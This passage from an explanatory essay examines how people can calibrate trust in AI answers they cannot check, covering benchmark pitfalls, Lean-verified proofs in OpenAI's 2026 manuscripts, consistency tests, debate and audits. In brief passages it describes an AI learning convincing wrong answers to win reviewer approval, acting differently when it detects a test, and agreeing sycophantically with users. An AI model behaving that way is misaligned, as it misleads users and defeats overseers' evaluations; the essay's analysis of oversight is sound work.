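Only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. If the exercise had taught people to recognise the AI's errors, the last row should have risen. Reliance fell most noticeably among those who saw the AI's worst cases first, though the order of the cases had no significant effect. Participants spent an average of about 51 minutes on the study, so they may also have been tired by the time they reached the last ten reviews.

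The exercise was also a poor guide to how often the AI was wrong. The researchers had set the AI's accuracy in the exercise at 50% to avoid revealing how good it was. Across all the groups, participants estimated that the AI had judged an average of 5.8 of the first ten reviews correctly, when the true number was eight. Seeing the AI get four out of eight right in the exercise would have given them no reason to raise that estimate, and their average estimate after the last ten reviews was again 5.8. A user who studies a list of an AI's failures also needs to know how common they are, or she may reject more right answers than wrong ones.

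### Checking the figure itself

An honestly published accuracy figure can still be wrong for a user's purposes. Yin and colleagues had four models with 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accuracy on the 500 daters, and found 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions and were right 80% of the time. For their second experiment, they found another 40 dates on which a model with 60% accuracy was right every time. They chose these dates to make the experiment fair, but a seller could choose questions the same way to make a weak product look perfect.

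A seller can also benefit from luck, without choosing the questions, by running several tests and publishing only the best score. Suppose an AI's true accuracy is 80% and a company runs ten equally difficult tests of 100 questions each. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the ten will be about 86% on average. If the company publishes only that score, it overstates the AI's accuracy by about 6 points. A buyer therefore needs to know how many tests the company ran to interpret the published score.

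Leaked test questions, whose answers an AI may have memorised in training, cause a different error. The income predictor that Behzad and colleagues used was right about 90% of the people in its training data and 80% of people it had not seen. They reported the 80%, as they should, but someone who tested it on its own training data would have published the 90%. If only some of the questions leaked and the AI gets all of those right:

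score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × accuracy on new questions

An AI that answers about 70% of new questions correctly will score about 76% on a test if a fifth of the questions leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. If half leaked, it will score about 85%. Users asking new questions will still get correct answers about 70% of the time.

Errors in an answer key usually make a good AI look less accurate than it is. On two-option questions, they have the same effect as a user judging an advisor by her own mistaken answers. If 10% of the key is wrong and the AI's errors are independent of the key's, an AI with 95% accuracy scores 86% and one with 80% accuracy scores 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 12.

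Many tests of programming ability check an AI's code automatically. If the checks reject every correct solution to 10% of the tasks, an AI that solves every task correctly can score only 90%. A higher score would be suspicious, because the AI must have passed checks that correct code fails, perhaps by having seen the expected solution. An AI that has memorised a faulty test can therefore outscore one that can do the work.

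Even an honest and accurately graded test may not resemble the work the AI is later used for. He and colleagues point out that AI systems often have to give advice on data unlike their test data, which makes the published accuracy figure unreliable.

### What independent testing adds

An independent tester has less reason than the seller to publish only the best result. It can also have specialists check the answer key and keep its questions secret so that they are less likely to leak. If it publishes scores by type of question, a user can look up the score for the type closest to her own question. But the tester can't know what she will ask, and its score applies only to the version it tested. If a company changes the model behind a chatbot, the published figure may go out of date without users noticing.

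These experiments don't show whether ordinary users look for such results, because the researchers gave participants the figures. A chatbot user would have to find a score and work out which model it described. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people saw several facts about two models at a time and chose one to predict whether offenders would commit new crimes. They paid most attention to how much training data a model had, who had made it and its stated accuracy. They were less likely to consider whether the training data were relevant to the task.

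## How can anyone calibrate trust in an AI whose work they cannot check?

An independent tester can score an AI only on questions whose answers somebody knows. Users also ask questions whose answers they can't judge, such as whether a long proof is correct or whether a pension plan is sound for the next forty years. They will find out late or never whether the AI was right. To calibrate their trust, they need evidence they can recognise without understanding the subject.

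### Goldman's novice

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts, so she can't check the experts' answers against her own. Goldman lists five things she could consider instead: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

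A layperson comparing two experts can seldom follow their arguments, because the premises are usually claims that only an expert can assess. But she can watch how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly to almost everything, so a user can learn very little from their speed and fluency. The user also usually hears from only one chatbot, with no opponent to raise objections.

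Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject. The closest thing an AI has to a credential is its test scores, which can be flawed. We also learn less from even a fair exam about an AI than about a person. People who examine doctors have seen how those who pass go on to treat patients, but nobody has that experience with a model released last week.

A source's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader therefore learns little when another company-funded report avoids an unfavourable conclusion. The same caution applies when an AI company reports on its own model.

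Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that he has some special knowledge without understanding his methods. This works only if the novice can eventually see the outcomes, which the chatbot user cannot do.

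*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between judging an issue and judging the people who give opinions on it. Goldman chose to judge the people, because a novice has little hope of settling a question that divides experts. With some AI answers, however, a computer can help judge the issue.

### Answers that a machine can check

Some answers, such as the factors of 8,051, are much easier to verify than to find. A head teacher who couldn't draw up a timetable for thirty teachers can still use a spreadsheet to check that an AI's timetable doesn't put anyone in two rooms at once, so she doesn't need to trust the AI. Even an AI that gets the timetable right once in ten attempts would be useful, because she could keep rejecting timetables until one passed.

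Mathematical proofs can work the same way if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. The writer states the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof in code, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't require understanding why the theorem matters, and it is equally thorough however long the proof is.

AI companies have not always supplied such code with their results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, and the company acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published that August, the model also wrote each argument in Lean.

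On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, far more than experts could quickly read. They came largely from an unreleased model and were grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formalisation and 216 did not.

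A reader has good reason to accept the formal theorems in the first group, even if she knows nothing else about the model. For the second group, she depends on the model's general reliability and on whatever human readers have found. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results might contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

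OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised fourteen more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). These seventeen make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the share with errors could be much higher, because few people had read them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

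Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and that number affects how much to trust the unformalised results. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. Of its 374 apparent solutions, 74, or about 20%, will be wrong. If it had solved 300 of only 400 problems, the same 2% rate would have produced about two wrong proofs among 302 apparent solutions.

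### What a passed check leaves open

A Lean check can succeed even when the formal theorem isn't the one the author meant. Suppose someone tries to solve the famous open problem of proving that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. If their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the proof takes one line and Lean will accept it. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem, which is much less work than reading the whole proof, but a novice usually can't do it.

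The code can also prove something different from the accompanying paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and published Lean code with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the code with OpenAI's paper and finds, for example, that one estimate is stronger in the paper than in the code. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

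The result may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true could rely on the code, but anyone building on an argument in the paper would have to check that argument separately.

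Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formalisation also does not show that a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be valid, but a reader who took the Lean code as evidence of originality would have been misled.

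A computer can check the answers to only a few everyday questions in this way. No one can prove from definitions alone that ice shrinks pimples, and a program can confirm that a pension calculation adds up but not what shares will return.

### Answers that don't fit together

A user who can't tell whether an AI's answers are right can test whether they are consistent. Suppose she inherits three paintings and asks a chatbot, in separate conversations, which is older in each pair. Of the eight possible sets of answers, two are contradictory, with A older than B, B older than C, and C older than A, or the reverse. The other six each give a possible order, and only one is true. A chatbot that guessed at random would contradict itself 25% of the time and give a consistent but wrong order 62.5% of the time.

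She can use the contradictions to work out a minimum error rate. If the chatbot gives circular answers on 12% of such sets, at least one of the three answers in each of those sets is wrong, so at least 4% of all its answers are wrong. The test can't give her a maximum, because a chatbot that dated every painting by the same mistaken rule would never contradict itself.

The same test works for probabilities. If a chatbot gives a business a 60% chance of surviving for five years and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of failing in that time, the two figures add up to 115%, so at least one must be off by 7.5 percentage points or more. But a chatbot that gave every business a 50% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of failing would pass the test without helping an investor choose between them.

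Translating a text into another language and back is a popular consistency test, but it can miss errors that the AI makes consistently. If a chatbot has learned the wrong meaning for a Polish word, it may make the mistake in both directions and return the original English sentence. Developers can also weaken these tests by training an AI to give consistent answers. This training would remove some errors but might only make others harder to detect.

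### Asking several models

A user could ask three AIs the same question and trust the answer if they all agree. If each AI is right on 80% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer has a 98% chance of being right.

But the AIs may have learned from many of the same web pages. Suppose all three learned the wrong answer to 10% of the questions from a shared source and make independent errors on the rest, so that each is still right 80% of the time overall. All three are then right on 63% of questions and wrong on 10%, so a unanimous answer has only an 86% chance of being right.

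| Questions on which all three share an error | How often they agree | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 98% |
| 5% | 62% | 91% |
| 10% | 73% | 86% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% |

The AIs agree more often as their shared errors increase, so a user who took frequent agreement as a good sign would become more confident as that agreement became less reliable. Asking more AIs doesn't solve the problem. If they share errors on 10% of questions, a unanimous answer from ten AIs has only a 73% chance of being right. Independent slips often prevent all ten from giving the right answer, but when they share an error, they all give the same wrong answer.

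Goldman makes the same point about experts, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers. A second expert's opinion adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In the example with 10% shared errors, a second AI agrees with the first 89% of the time when the first is right and 56% when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. With independent errors, the figures would be 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4.

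Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may have chosen their guru on good grounds, which would make their loyalty some evidence. That argument doesn't help much when two AIs have picked up the same mistake from the same web page.

When two AIs disagree, the user often learns more than when they agree, because at least one answer must be wrong and the question is worth taking to an expert. But she still doesn't know which AI to believe. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new results, the model called it a serious hallucination. The proof might be wrong, or the older model might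 have been unable to follow it.

How the user asks also matters. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* reports that a ChatGPT model agreed with the researchers' concern about the mismatch between the paper and the code. The researchers appear to have described that concern in their question, and chatbots tend to agree with the user, so the model's answer adds little evidence beyond the researchers' own comparison.

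### Critics and debates

An AI can also look for faults in another AI's work. If a chatbot finds no unusual clauses in a long lease, the tenant can ask a second AI to look for one. If the second AI points to clause 14, she only has to read that paragraph, not the whole lease.

When the critic finds nothing, how much she learns depends on how good the critic is. Suppose 10% of the leases that the first AI passes contain an unusual clause. If the critic would find 70% of these, a finding of nothing lowers the risk from 10% to about 3%. If it shares most of the first AI's weaknesses and would find only 20%, the risk falls to about 8%.

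In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. As with Goldman's two experts, the user can see whether one side leaves objections unanswered. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for its weakest point. The judge may then need to settle only the one step the debaters still dispute.

Jones and colleagues' experiments give some support to this idea, because their chatbots occasionally conceded when defending a wrong answer but almost never when defending a right one. Participants heard only one side, so they might have caught more errors if a second chatbot had argued against the first.

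A debate between AIs is less useful when judging the disputed step requires expertise. If one AI claims that a lemma fails in eight dimensions and the other denies it, a judge who doesn't know what the lemma means can only go by how the two sides sound. Two debaters who share a false belief may also never dispute it.

Training can make reviewers' approval a weaker sign that an AI's answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and reviewers approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. An approved answer then has an 88% chance of being right. If the developer rewards the AI for winning approval, it may learn to give wrong answers that look better, without becoming right more often. If reviewers then approve 60% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises from 72% to 81%, which looks like progress, but the chance that an approved answer is right falls to 78%.

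### From questions with known answers to questions without them

When a user can't check an AI's answers, she might test it on similar questions that she can check. If it gets 95% of those right, she might expect the same accuracy on her own questions. This assumes that, among otherwise similar questions, the AI is no more likely to be wrong when nobody can check.

An AI's accuracy on questions people can check might not predict its accuracy on the rest. The questions nobody can check are often the hardest. Developers can also train an AI more effectively where they know the right answers, so it may be better at those questions than at others. And if an AI behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results will be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

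A user could try to allow for difficulty by extrapolating from easier questions whose answers can be checked. Suppose an AI is right on 98%, 94%, 88% and 80% of questions at four increasing levels of difficulty, and nobody can check its answers at a fifth, harder level. A straight line fitted to the four figures predicts 75% at the fifth level. But the drops have been growing, from 4 points to 6 to 8, and if the next is 10, accuracy will be 70%. Both trends fit the known results reasonably well, and accuracy could also collapse at the fifth level for a reason that never arose at the first four.

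All the formalised proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts passed the check, but this is not good evidence that the unformalised ones are sound. A proof counts as formalised only if it passes, so the formalised proofs would have a perfect record even if most of the others were wrong. It would be more informative to know how many formalisations OpenAI attempted, how many failed, and whether they failed because the proof was wrong or because it was hard to translate.

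Experts could learn more by choosing 50 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and checking them thoroughly. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident, in the sense used for the earlier random checks, that no more than about 6% of the rest were wrong. This would take a lot of work, but it would replace the assumption about similarity with a random sample.

Researchers can also test the checking methods. They could give novices questions that only experts can answer, let them use critics, debates or several models, and have experts mark the results. A method that helped the novices might also help experts with questions they can't answer. That is another extrapolation, though, and it could fail if an AI makes new kinds of errors on the harder questions.

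### When an AI corrects the expert

Many people will encounter AI through a professional who uses it, such as a doctor or financial adviser. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied how trust changes when an AI catches such an expert's mistake. They analysed data from 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human advisor in a simulated chat and could not check the advice themselves.

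Nothing went wrong for some participants, while for others the advisor at first missed that a course was invalid. Depending on the group, the advisor then discovered the mistake by checking a rule book, by asking an AI, or through an automatic warning from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The table shows how likely participants said they would be to use the advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

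| Who checks the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the advisor asks | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Mistakes significantly reduced trust in the advisor and willingness to return. The drop was smallest with automatic checking, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the AI significantly more when they had seen it catch a mistake than when there had been nothing to catch.

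Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people hold the human expert responsible even when an AI makes the correction, although they did not ask participants about responsibility directly. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation under the Beta model. Someone who starts at Beta(8, 2) for both the advisor and the AI should lower her estimate for the advisor from 80% to 73% after one mistake, but raise the one for the AI only to 82% after one success. With 109 people in the groups that had an AI, the study could easily have missed such a small increase.

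The AI was also right every time it intervened. In practice it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and a client who couldn't recognize it as one might lose trust in an advisor who had been right. Advisors also have a reason to hide genuine corrections, since clients may be less likely to return after seeing a mistake. An advisor could run the AI's check in private and show the client only the finished schedule. The client would get the same valid schedule but would learn less about how often her advisor was wrong, so someone else would have to keep a record of the advisor's mistakes.

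### Trusting the people who check

One view is that users of AI don't need to check its work, because institutions can do it for them. A patient who takes an antibiotic can't assess its chemistry, and if she recovers, she can't be sure the drug cured her. She relies on the researchers who tested it, the regulator who examined their results and the pharmacist who supplied it. Goldman's account supports this view, because once novices have confirmed a few experts' track records, those experts can train and assess others, so that trust extends to people whose records no novice has seen. Independent auditors could assess AI systems in the same way.

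The opposing view is that trust based on audits is only as reliable as the auditors' information about outcomes. A drug regulator can compare how many patients recovered with the drug and without it. An auditor who judges a chatbot's marriage advice by whether it sounds sensible doesn't know how the marriages turned out. If he counts every answer as right unless he notices an error, he will overstate the chatbot's accuracy, just as a user would. Five auditors who use the same method will report about the same figure, and their agreement will make that figure look well established.

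Independence matters as well as access. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another prize problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists reviews it. The committee has everything it needs to judge the proof, provided its members can follow it. Until the proof is released, everyone else has to trust the physicists' skill and impartiality and cannot look for errors they have missed.

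Users can also mistake an institution's involvement for its approval. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence before it released the 722 manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group as an independent panel that OpenAI formed. The group had recommended that companies release documentation and, where possible, formal proofs. But Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

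The two views are compatible, because an institution can sometimes obtain outcomes that no individual user could. The woman who held ice to her pimple could not know whether it would have shrunk anyway. A researcher could randomly assign 400 people with pimples to use ice or not, then compare the two groups the next morning. An auditor could then check a chatbot's answer about ice against the result. The auditor could even test advice on personal matters by giving half of a group of volunteers access to the chatbot and asking everyone a year later how things had turned out. That would show whether the advice helped on average, but not which answers were right. Without such a trial, an auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers with what experts already believe, and will miss any errors the chatbot shares with the experts.
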